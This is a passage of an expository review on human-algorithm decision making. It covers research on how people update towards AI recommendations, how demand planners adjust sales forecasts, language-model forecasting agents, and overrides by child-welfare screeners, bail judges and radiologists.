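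Publishing an algorithm's accuracy may overcome distrust of it, but it doesn't help a person who overrates her own judgement. She needs to find out how often she is wrong, and people appear to be bad at working this out on their own. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked online workers to make predictions about loan applicants and criminal defendants awaiting trial, using a risk assessment. Almost every way of presenting the assessment improved the workers' predictions. But whichever presentation they saw, the workers could not judge the accuracy of their own predictions or the assessment's, and they did not rely on the assessment more when it performed better.

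*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) gives the most detailed recent evidence on how people move towards a recommendation. Each of the 377 participants saw up to 160 photographs of faces and, for each one, stated the probability that the person was over 21. The participant then saw an AI system's prediction, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise the answer. About half of the participants were told how the system had been trained and how accurate it was.

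Participants hardly changed their answers when the recommendation confirmed a confident first answer. They changed them somewhat when they had been unsure, and most when the recommendation contradicted a nearly certain first answer. The odds calculation described earlier implies nearly the opposite. A recommendation with a likelihood ratio of 3 should raise a probability of 50% to 75%, but a probability of 5% only to about 14%. Someone who moves 30% of the way towards a fixed figure of 80% goes from 50% to 59%, and from 5% to nearly 28%.

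Two rules of this second kind predicted the participants' answers better than a flexible version of the odds calculation. Under the first, people move their belief a fixed proportion of the way towards a set figure that is consistent with the recommendation. Under the second, they move it part of the way towards the nearest belief that is consistent with the recommendation, and don't move it if it already is. Both rules resemble the constant weighting that Balakrishnan and colleagues found, because the size of the move depends on the distance to the target and not on how good the person's reasons were.

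The same pattern appeared whether or not participants had been told the system's accuracy. Kovach and colleagues also found it when they divided the data by round, by ability and by whether the AI was right. This suggests that neither practice nor being told the system's accuracy does much to remove the pattern.

It is less clear that the pattern is a mistake. Kovach and colleagues point out that there is no single correct way to update on a recommendation of unknown reliability. A participant who is 95% sure about a stranger's age may well be overconfident, in which case a large revision is sensible. Unlike Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiment, this one also gave participants no separate facts to weigh against the AI's. The pattern is most clearly harmful for someone whose confidence rests on a decisive fact, such as a screener who has heard a credible threat. If she moves furthest towards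 the score when it contradicts her most, she will disregard more of her own information in the cases where she has the most.

### Feedback, few features and stable rules

The good results in these experiments depended on conditions that many workplaces lack. Holstein and colleagues' participants saw the true price within moments of each practice prediction, and this feedback apparently led some of them to stop using the type of heating. A call screener may wait two years to learn what happened to a child, if she finds out at all. If the notice about missing features leads her to adjust for something the model has already captured, she will have no quick feedback to correct her.

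Participants also had only eight facts to consider. Even those who received no notice learned to use the ratings and the bathrooms, which may be why reminders made so little difference. Holstein and colleagues expect that reminders could be more useful where people face hundreds of features and slow feedback, as at a hotline. Feature transparency would presumably be more useful there too, but the Colorado model had 461 features, and a list that long is much harder to act on than being told that an algorithm has A and lacks B.

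The hidden facts in the house-price study were also unusually convenient. Each had a definite value, such as a rating of 8 out of 10, and the designers knew in advance which facts participants would have and the model would lack. A hotline's designers do not know in advance what a caller will say, so instead of highlighting it, they can only remind the screener that the model's prediction does not take the call into account.

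The screener also has to turn the remark into a number, and asking only for the adjustment might carry a risk. Holstein and colleagues cite research in which people who had to explain the basis of a complex judgement switched to criteria that were easier to express but less reliable. A screener who must justify 10 extra points might settle on the detail that sounds best in writing. Ibrahim and colleagues' method requires only a figure, but an organisation that collects such figures will probably want reasons for them.

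The harm from constant weighting depends less on artificial conditions, since it follows from arithmetic whenever the value of a person's knowledge varies between cases. If the missing fact were always worth about 26 units, no weight would do better than one half for a manager whose own errors were also typically 26 units. The harm grows as the value of the missing fact becomes more uneven, so that it is usually trivial but occasionally decisive. The range of 20% to 61% therefore describes the products in that experiment, and the harm at a hotline or a warehouse could fall above or below it.

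Most of the participants in these studies were not professionals, and Green and Chen warn that the behaviour of online workers does not directly indicate what judges or loan officers do. Experience may teach professionals which facts matter, as browsing seems to have taught some of the house-price participants, but the experienced participants were also the most ready to dismiss the model.

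## Do adjustments improve sales forecasts in firms?

Manufacturers and retailers use sales forecasts to decide how much of each product to make or order. Software first forecasts each product's sales from its past sales, often with exponential smoothing, a weighted average in which recent periods count most. Employees called demand planners then adjust the forecast if something is about to happen that past sales don't reflect, such as a promotion, a price change or the loss of a large customer.

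In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) describe the companies as a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of household cleaning products and a national retailer. At each company, staff from departments such as sales, marketing and production met to review the software's forecasts and agree on final figures. They consulted promotional plans, weather forecasts, stock levels and recent errors. The drug company held 17 of these meetings a month.

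The three manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their monthly forecasts. The retailer changed far fewer, partly because its four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to make every week.

### How researchers score an adjustment

Researchers need three numbers for each product and period: the software's forecast, the final forecast and actual sales. They then calculate

change in error = 100 × (|final forecast − sales| − |software's forecast − sales|) / sales.

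A negative result means that the adjustment helped. In an example from Fildes and Goodwin, the software predicts 600 units, the planner raises this to 650, and the company sells 580. The error grows from 20 units to 70, an increase equal to 8.6% of sales. The planner should have lowered the forecast. An adjustment in the wrong direction always makes the error larger.

A sales forecast can be at most 100% too low, but it can be too high by any percentage. If a company forecasts 400 units and sells 100, the error is 300%, whereas if it forecasts 100 and sells 400, the error is only 75%. The average percentage error therefore favours planners who lower forecasts, and a few products that hardly sold can dominate it. The median is less sensitive to such cases.

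Luck also affects the score. Suppose the right adjustment is +10 units, but sales are normally distributed around their expected level with a standard deviation of 30 units. Sales will fall below the software's forecast 37% of the time, and the right adjustment will then appear to be in the wrong direction. If the right adjustment is +60 units, this will happen only about 2% of the time.

### Results by direction and size

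Adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often made forecasts worse. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, gives detailed figures, which may differ slightly from the published ones.

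| Adjustments | Number | Average error before | Average error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

The manufacturers' upward adjustments reduced the median error but raised the average, because a minority of them made the forecasts much worse. Across all the manufacturers' adjustments, the average error fell by only 3.6 percentage points. Downward adjustments reduced the average error by about 20 points, while upward ones increased it by about 10.

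The seemingly terrible results of the retailer's upward adjustments are not a fair test of its forecasters' judgement. Fildes and Goodwin found that the forecasters were often estimating how much stock the shops needed, not how much they would sell. If the software predicted sales of 500, a forecaster might enter 550 so the shops would be unlikely to run out. This may have been a sensible amount to stock, but the company called it a forecast, and managers elsewhere in the company could easily have mistaken it for a prediction of sales.

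Fildes and colleagues split the adjustments at the median size and counted how often those in each half moved the forecast in the right direction.

| Adjustments | Smaller half | Larger half |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, upward | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, downward | 77% | 82% |

They suggest that planners make large changes only when they have reliable information, and small ones when they are hedging. Fildes and Goodwin add that planners seemed to make some small changes mainly to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told them that people adjust more forecasts early in a meeting than late, when they are tired and feel they have done enough. Luck must also explain part of the difference between large and small adjustments, because it hides the value of a correct small adjustment more easily than that of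 a large one.

Small adjustments took up managers' time, but removing them did not reliably improve the forecasts. Fildes and colleagues tested the effect of forbidding them by cancelling the smallest half of the adjustments in later forecasts from the same companies. For the manufacturers, the median error fell from 21.7% to 20.0% for upward adjustments but hardly changed for downward ones, and the average error rose for both.

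A statistical correction worked better. The researchers used roughly the first 80% of the data to estimate how much weight to give the software's forecast and the planner's adjustment, then applied those weights to the rest. This resembles Ibrahim and colleagues' idea of using the person's adjustment as an input to the algorithm. For the manufacturers' upward adjustments, the correction cut the average error from 42.5% to 32.9%, about the same as the software's 32.3%. The correction's median error was 18.9%, against 21.0% for the software and 21.7% for the planners, which suggests that the adjustments contained some useful information but the planners gave it too much weight.

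These comparisons also depend on the quality of the software. Fildes and colleagues describe its methods as far from best practice, and at the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate than the software's forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin found that some companies fitted their statistical methods to only the last six months of sales. Some of the planners' advantage may therefore have come from correcting poor forecasts rather than adding information the software lacked, and they might have improved better forecasts less.

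### The same pattern in 147,000 forecasts

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets later combined data from six studies, with about 147,000 forecasts, in *Forecast value added in demand planning* (2025). Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products, although the results varied between datasets. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse. Downward adjustments usually helped, particularly when they were large.

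A count of products does not measure the total benefit, since a few large gains could outweigh many small losses. More troubling, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or not very informative cues. Correcting the adjusted forecasts for bias did improve them, as the statistical correction had in the four companies.

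### Optimism, noise and pressure from colleagues

Optimism could explain why upward adjustments do worse. Among the manufacturers' upward adjustments, 34% were in the wrong direction and 32% were in the right direction but too large. Of the downward adjustments, 47% were in the right direction but too small, which still improves the forecast. Planners thus tended to overestimate the effect of good news and underestimate the effect of bad news.

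Bad timing does not seem to be the main reason planners adjust forecasts in the wrong direction. If planners had predicted the effect of a promotion correctly but expected it a month too soon, their adjustment in the following month should usually have been in the right direction. But Fildes and colleagues found that 43% of upward adjustments made after a wrong-direction adjustment were also in the wrong direction.

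Planners may also react to noise, the random movements in sales that people find easy to explain after the fact. In an example from Fildes and Goodwin, a planner says that customers stocked up before a price rise, then explains why the same customers didn't do so the year before. Each explanation sounds reasonable, but an explanation that could fit either result is a poor basis for an adjustment. In their conference talk *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) name a large error in the previous forecast as another reason planners intervene, but if chance caused that error, there is no reason to expect it again.

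However, recent changes in sales can be informative. At the four companies, adjustments in the same direction as the latest change improved accuracy the most. They reduced the median error by 6.1 percentage points after a rise and 12.1 points after a fall, whereas adjustments in the opposite direction made little difference. Fildes and colleagues suspect that the event behind the adjustment had often already begun to affect sales.

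Other departments influence the figure too. Sales and marketing staff tend to be enthusiastic about their own promotions, and they sit in the meetings that approve the forecasts. In an earlier study that Fildes and colleagues cite, 92% of forecasters at a multinational company thought that organisational politics influenced their forecasts. The drug company's staff preferred to forecast too high, although they called accuracy an important goal. Forecasters elsewhere have also confused sales with stock, as the retailer did. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, reports a 2024 finding by Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov that forecasters overestimate sales because they fail to separate a forecast from a plan to meet demand.

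These causes are hard to tell apart from the figures alone. A planner who expects too much of a promotion and one who gives in to the marketing director may enter the same number. Written reasons would help, but none of the four companies collected them effectively. Three had software with a notes feature, but their planners couldn't use the notes to explain past adjustments to the researchers. The companies also didn't estimate the effect of each piece of information separately. Fildes and colleagues warn that planners who skip this step may count the same influence twice.

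### Discouraging needless changes

In a laboratory, researchers can control when there is a good reason to adjust. In *Judgmental forecasts of time series affected by special events*, Goodwin and Fildes (1999) asked people to forecast series that mostly followed a regular pattern but were sometimes disturbed by events such as promotions. They varied how noisy the series were, how well information about an event predicted its effect, and whether people saw a statistical forecast.

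When no special event is due, forecasters should usually leave a reliable statistical forecast unchanged. When there is a promotion, they should start from that forecast and add only the promotion's effect. The participants tended instead to change highly reliable forecasts and ignore forecasts that would have been ideal baselines for an adjustment. Having a statistical forecast improved their accuracy under some conditions, but they were far from making the best use of it.

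Fildes and colleagues found that the professional planners in the four companies generally gave the software's forecast too much weight, and noted the contrast with the laboratory result. The difference might be because the planners worked with the software every month and often had to start from its figure.

*Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000), by Goodwin, tested three ways to reduce needless changes:

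- The statistical forecast stood unless the person explicitly asked to change it.
- The person had to record a reason for any change.
- The person entered an adjustment instead of a new forecast.

Requiring people to request a change to the statistical forecast, or to give a reason for one, led them to use the forecast better and improved accuracy. Asking them for an adjustment was less successful. Ibrahim and colleagues' method is meant for people who have good grounds to adjust, so their results need not conflict with this one. A box that asks for an adjustment doesn't by itself discourage people with no relevant information from adjusting, and may even encourage them to.

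Feedback may not be enough to stop people from making needless adjustments. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept adjusting forecasts even though a display showed that this was reducing accuracy and losing them money. Requiring people to request a change or give a reason for it, unlike feedback, takes effect before they make the change. But planners in a company could meet this requirement by choosing "promotion" from a list every time, so someone would have to compare the recorded reasons with later sales.

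### How an average can hide useful knowledge

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, measured profit instead of forecast error. They studied a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven tool when deciding which parts to keep in stock. Merchants' views of future demand mattered to these decisions, even though nobody had to state a new forecast.

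Kesavan and Kushwaha found that merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. The overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing but reduced it for mature and declining products.

A plausible explanation is that sales records are less informative for a newer part. The number of cars that need it may be rising for reasons that a merchant understands but the tool can't yet detect in the data. A mature part has a long sales history, which leaves less for the merchant to add. The experiment measured how the overrides affected profit, which alone doesn't show what the merchants knew.

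The average effect of overrides is a poor guide to policy. Suppose that without overrides, growing products would earn a profit of 20 and other products a profit of 80. If overrides raise profit by 10% on growing products and lower it by 10% on the others, total profit is 22 + 72, or 94. A manager who looked only at the total would ban overrides, which would return profit to 100. Allowing them only for growing products would raise it to 102.

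The same reasoning applies to the direction of a forecast adjustment, but a rule based on direction is harder to apply. A retailer can base a rule on whether a part is new because it knows this before anyone overrides the tool. A manufacturer that banned all upward adjustments would avoid many bad ones, but it could not account for a promotion missing from the software's data. Fildes and Goodwin therefore consider a complete ban unrealistic for most companies and recommend that planners make upward adjustments with more care and better market information.

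### Can language models make the adjustment?

Language models can read promotional plans and calendars, so several recent systems use them to do the planner's job. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, built one at the travel company Trip.com. The forecasting model TimesFM first predicts daily ticket sales for one Chinese air route. A language-model agent then looks for events that the forecast may have missed and checks what happened in the same period of earlier years.

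The agent can't alter past sales or overwrite the original forecast. It must record evidence and a confidence level for each change, and it is instructed to make no change if the forecast already reflects the event. These rules combine Goodwin's requirement to give a reason with a precaution against counting the same event twice.

The longest test covered 126 days, starting on 31 December 2025 and including four public holidays. The table shows the average error in units that the company rescaled to conceal its sales. The figures for other days are derived from the published averages. Prophet, the forecasting program described earlier, had information about holidays.

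| Period | TimesFM alone | TimesFM with the agent's adjustments | Prophet |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Year (3 days) | 304 | 28 | 241 |
| Spring Festival (9 days) | 743 | 89 | 509 |
| Qingming (3 days) | 324 | 169 | 199 |
| Labor Day (5 days) | 516 | 59 | 188 |
| Other days (106) | 204 | 205 | 153 |
| All 126 days | 260 | 186 | 183 |

The agent made the holiday forecasts much more accurate and left the other days almost unchanged, which planners often fail to do. Prophet was more accurate on ordinary days, so its average error over the whole period was slightly lower. Applying the agent's holiday adjustments to a better starting forecast might have been more accurate than either.

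However, the agent's knowledge was not private. For the Spring Festival, it scaled daily sales from the 2025 holiday to the 2026 level, a rule that a company could build into its software without a language model. The test also covered only one route and used a system the company had developed itself, and Liao and colleagues did not compare the agent with human planners.

*Beyond Naïve Prompting* (Ashok, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested language models more broadly, on 71 kinds of forecasting task from retail, energy, transport and other fields. Each task included a text with information needed for an accurate forecast. In one approach, the language model received a numerical forecast and revised it using the text. With this approach, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced the error score of one forecasting program, Chronos, from 0.492 to 0.110, while a very small language model, with about a billion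 parameters, raised it to 0.634.

Ashok and colleagues also asked the models to explain how the text should affect the forecast. In 75% of tasks, the best models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, explained the effect correctly and reduced the error in the affected period by at least half. In other cases, models explained the effect correctly but didn't halve the error. The researchers call this the "Execution Gap". A planner who knows that a promotion will raise sales, but not by how many units, has a similar problem. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

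Because the text mattered in every task, the benchmark could not show whether a model would leave a good forecast alone when the text was irrelevant. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) gives some reason for concern. It tested older models on repeated decisions about how much stock to order, where following the latest demand is a mistake if that demand is only random variation. In one condition, GPT-4o moved its order towards the latest demand in at least 82.5% of decisions, and in all of them when its previous error had been large. Human participants in an older experiment left their order unchanged more than 60% of the time, even after large errors.

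Language models can also miss the events that planners are supposed to catch. *The Forecast Critic* (2025) asked models to judge whether forecasts were reasonable, using artificial sales data with promotions. The best F1 score, which combines the share of bad forecasts detected with the share of warnings that were correct, was 0.84 out of 1. All the models struggled most when past promotions had raised sales but the forecast showed no increase for an upcoming one.

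Another approach is to turn the text into features. *EventCast* (2026) uses a language model to summarise upcoming events for an online retailer, then trains a forecasting model on the summaries and past sales. In one comparison, its average error at the shortest horizon was 0.368, versus 0.375 for ChronosX, which received the same events as separate inputs.

In *Human vs Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru, 2023), 123 people and five language models forecast retail sales with the help of statistical forecasts. ChatGPT-4 and Bing were about as accurate as the people, and the three weaker models were less accurate. Both people and models made larger errors during promotions. Language models have improved greatly since then, so this result is a poor guide to how a current model would compare with a planner.

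A person and a language model may also do better together. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) had people review a language model's stock orders and concluded that the people added value because their judgements about the same context differed somewhat from the model's. For example, they lowered the model's orders for a blazer in summer and raised them as autumn approached. They also tended to intervene just after demand had jumped, when it is hardest to tell a real change from noise.

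A language model working alone would still need someone to give it the context. Planners at the four companies Fildes and colleagues studied got some of it by telephone or in meetings, and a model could use that information only if somebody recorded it.

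## Do officials and clinicians improve on risk scores when they depart from them?

Officials who override a risk score often never find out whether they were right, whereas a demand planner learns within weeks how much the company sold, whether or not she changed the forecast. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, for example, nobody can observe whether he would have come back to court if released. Researchers have therefore relied on unusual circumstances, such as a software fault or the near-random assignment of judges, to tell good overrides from bad ones.

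### A fault in Allegheny County's scores

Allegheny County introduced a risk score at its child-welfare hotline in August 2016. For each child in a referral, one model estimated the risk of placement outside the home and another the risk of a further referral. The software converted both estimates to scores from 1 to 20 and showed the screener the highest score for any child in the referral. If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the software labelled the investigation "mandatory", but the screener could still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

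The county later discovered that some of the scores were wrong. Database queries had returned zeros for facts that were in the records, so the models scored some families as if parts of their history did not exist. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study how screeners respond to wrong scores. They calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones screeners saw. Most differences were small, but some changed whether the "mandatory" label appeared.

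The final data covered 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017. The researchers had excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate, such as reports of sexual abuse, and families already under investigation.

The scores influenced which families the screeners investigated. After the agency adopted the tool, screeners investigated 71% of referrals whose correct score was in the mandatory range, up from 58%. The overall share of referrals they investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the agency investigates as many families as its resources allow.

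The screeners did not follow the scores blindly, though, and they departed from them more often when the scores were wrong.

| Referrals after the tool arrived | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All those labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Those labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Shown score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Other referrals with a shown score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

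Whatever score the screen showed, screeners were about equally likely to investigate referrals that should have been mandatory, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. They were less successful with scores that were too high, and investigated noticeably fewer of those families only at the top of the range.

The decisions social workers made after visiting families were consistent with the screeners' choices. Among investigated families with a shown score of 11 to 15, social workers decided to provide services to more than half of those whose shown score was too low, but to only 15% of the others.

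### What the screeners were correcting

The screeners could look up the records that the models had misread. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the county's data system still held the correct facts, and that these screeners had learned to interpret them before the tool existed. A screener might see three earlier referrals in a file where the model had counted none. She would then be correcting a wrong value rather than adding a fact that the model was never designed to use. What screeners heard on the calls may also have helped, but the study can't separate its effect from that of the records.

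The screeners also didn't have to notice that a score was wrong. Suppose two families both have a shown score of 12, but the correct score is 12 for one and 18 for the other. A screener who estimates both correctly from the records, then averages her estimates with the shown scores, arrives at 12 and 15, so she will be more inclined to investigate the second family. The constant weighting that Balakrishnan and colleagues found in their experiments could therefore produce the Allegheny result. But it would make her estimate worse whenever the shown score was right and she had misread the file.

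The tool did not show screeners the factors behind a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of these factors might have exposed the fault, since a screener could have seen a zero where the file had a three. But they also think screeners might have trusted the list and stopped checking the records.

The study can't establish whether screeners improve on a score that is working properly. It treats the corrected score as the right answer, but that score is only a prediction. Screeners declined 34% of the investigations that were mandatory under the screen, and we can't tell from the data how many of those children were safe. The decision to provide services is a limited check, because it is made only for families that someone chose to investigate and reflects another worker's opinion.

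The corrected scores may also include facts that nobody had at the time of the call. Records change as a case develops, for instance when the agency identifies a different person as the perpetrator. If investigations caused some of these changes, the corrected scores would make the screeners look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect such changes to have affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

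### Overrides and racial disparities

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined how workers' overrides of the Allegheny tool affected racial disparities. According to the summary in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), the study found that the tool's predicted decisions were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding erroneous ones.

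De-Arteaga and colleagues found that after the tool was introduced, the share of referrals investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. This is compatible with the finding of Cheng and colleagues, who compared the decisions of workers who had the score with the score alone, rather than with decisions made before it was available. If following every score would have widened the racial gap, screeners could have kept it about the same by overriding enough of them.

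Seeing a score can also correct workers' own judgments. In a field experiment in child protection, *Better Together?* (2025) found that access to an algorithm's scores reduced racial disproportionality in investigations of low-scoring children. One possible explanation it offers is that workers began to compare a low-scoring Black child with other low-scoring children instead of relying on a stereotype.

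The gap can shrink without decisions becoming more accurate. For example, an agency could narrow it by investigating additional white families at random, which would protect few children. To tell whether the overrides were correct, researchers would need to know what happened to the children in each group, including those whose families the agency never visited.

### Bail judges and a working algorithm

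Judges in bail hearings decide whether a defendant can go free before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 of these judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city from October 2016 to March 2020. The law directed them to release most defendants while minimising misconduct. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

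In each of the 37,855 cases, the judge received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The report also included facts that the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless and the details of the charge. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

A judge may override the algorithm because she is more lenient or stricter than its designers, or because she disagrees about which defendants are risky. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of her defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

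Judges had detained some of those low-scoring defendants, which raises the selective labels problem again. The researchers addressed it by using the court's system for assigning cases. Defendants arrested at the same time and place go to whichever judge is on duty, so judges working comparable shifts see similar defendants. But some judges released just over 70% of them and others more than 95%. If a judge released everyone, the researchers could observe the misconduct rate for all her defendants, and that rate would apply to the other judges' defendants too.

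No judge released everyone, so the researchers estimated what the misconduct rate would have been if one had. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released, fitted a straight line and extended it to a release rate of 100%. For example, if misconduct were 12% for judges who released 80% of defendants and 13% for those who released 90%, the line would reach 14% at full release. The estimate from the real data was 14.7%.

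They then repeated the calculation for defendants below each of a series of score cut-offs. The algorithm recommended releasing just over 80% of defendants. They estimated that if the court had followed all of its recommendations, the misconduct rate among those released would have been 13.8%.

### How the judges performed

At the same release rate, misconduct among released defendants was on average 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than under the algorithm's. After allowing for chance variation in each judge's figures, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. The abstract of the 2025 journal version gives the same 90% and 10% figures.

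The overall figures also suggest that experienced judges did worse than chance. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if judges had released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these numbers imply that only about 9% of those they detained would have committed misconduct if released. The judges appear to have detained people who were, on average, safer than those they released. The 9% is very rough, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would change it by about six points.

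An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 points, and 69% did worse than chance, with a standard error of 14 points. The finding that most judges did worse than chance is therefore much less certain.

Both findings depend on the extended line. Without any assumption about how detained defendants would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. However, the most lenient judges released nearly all of the low-scoring defendants, so the line usually does not have to extend far beyond the data. When Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off, and allowed for every possible outcome among the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

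The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes. This suggests that the judges' poor results also did not come from pursuing a different goal, such as preventing violent crime even if more defendants missed court. A concern for racial fairness did not seem to explain the results either, since judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to produce smaller racial disparities.

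### What the better judges did differently

The better judges did not override the algorithm less often than the others, and they weighed the facts it used in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues therefore suspect that the two groups differed mainly in how they used facts the algorithm lacked.

The worse judges were less willing than the better ones to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although these facts were weak predictors of misconduct. They were more willing to release defendants charged with violence against an adult, although that charge did predict misconduct. In a survey, the worse judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

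The worse judges also reacted to events that had little to do with the case in front of them. Judges occasionally saw a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while free awaiting trial. Over the next four shifts, the worse judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. A different judge had usually released that defendant, so the worse judges were usually not responding to a mistake of their own.

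The researchers describe this evidence as suggestive. They sorted judges into the two groups by results, which partly reflect luck. But differences between judges persisted over time. A judge whose earlier cases suggested a misconduct rate 1 point above the algorithm's had a rate 0.69 points above it, on average, in her later cases.

It is hard to identify the judges who should have discretion, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise and years of experience did not predict who would do well. The only background that predicted performance was a career in law enforcement. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

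### Radiologists with and without a patient's history

The Allegheny and bail researchers could not control what people knew. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, could, because they ran an experiment. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Each radiologist always saw the X-ray, and saw the following additional information in different parts of the experiment:

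- nothing else
- an AI system's probabilities that various conditions were present
- the patient's clinical history, including the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results
- both the AI's probabilities and the history

The AI system, a 2019 image model called CheXpert, used only the X-ray and did not have the patient's history, which can matter a great deal. For example, a cloudy area on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is a likely explanation if the patient has had a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if not.

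Radiologists gave a probability for each condition and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and when one exists, doctors order it for only some patients. The researchers therefore measured accuracy by agreement with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists. Their main results concern two broad categories, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

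Having the patient's history reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the specialists' verdict by 4.0%. Seeing the AI's prediction had no significant effect on that gap, although it moved the radiologists' probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's and the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Having the history did not significantly change the effect of seeing the AI's prediction.

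The gain from the history may be slightly overstated, because the specialists had read the same histories before giving their assessments. Even so, it indicates that the radiologists could use facts the AI lacked.

The AI's average effect on radiologists' accuracy was near zero because it raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. Accuracy rose when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and fell when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range. It also rose among radiologists who had been unsure and fell among those who had been confident that the patient did not have the condition.

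### Underweighting the AI and ignoring the overlap

To find out where the radiologists went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted their answers to an equation based on odds:

log odds with the AI = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log odds without the AI.

For a perfect reasoner, b and d are both 1, and the likelihood ratio takes into account what she already knows. The radiologists' estimated values were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so they gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. With b at 0.26, a likelihood ratio of 3 moves a radiologist from 50% to 57% instead of 75%.

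This mistake alone would not explain the harm, because a radiologist who responds too weakly still moves in the right direction. The harm comes from a second mistake, which is to treat the AI's prediction as independent of the radiologist's own reading even though both came from the same X-ray. The equation fitted best on the assumption that radiologists did this.

In the earlier examples, double counting made people adjust their estimates too far. It can also make them adjust in the wrong direction when two people, or a person and a machine, have examined the same image. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain condition. After looking at a patient's X-ray, a radiologist puts the probability at 50%, and the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is well above 10%, the AI's prediction on its own is evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of nearly 4. If the radiologist treats it as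 independent evidence, she will raise her estimate to about 59%, even if she gives it a weight of only 0.26. But the AI's lower estimate is based on the same X-ray she read. If 40% of patients with this pair of readings have the condition, she should have lowered her estimate to 40%.

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' readings by what would happen if someone ignored the overlap but otherwise gave the AI full weight. They then measured how the AI's prediction had actually changed the radiologists' average error, on a scale from 0 to 1.

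| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Actual change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, the gains and losses almost cancel out, which matches the lack of an average effect. Kong and colleagues estimated that online workers and language models shared very little evidence. Such overlap is a much greater danger for a radiologist whose AI system has analyzed the same image.

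The effect also varied between radiologists, and about 48% of them became more accurate with the AI's prediction.

### Dividing the cases

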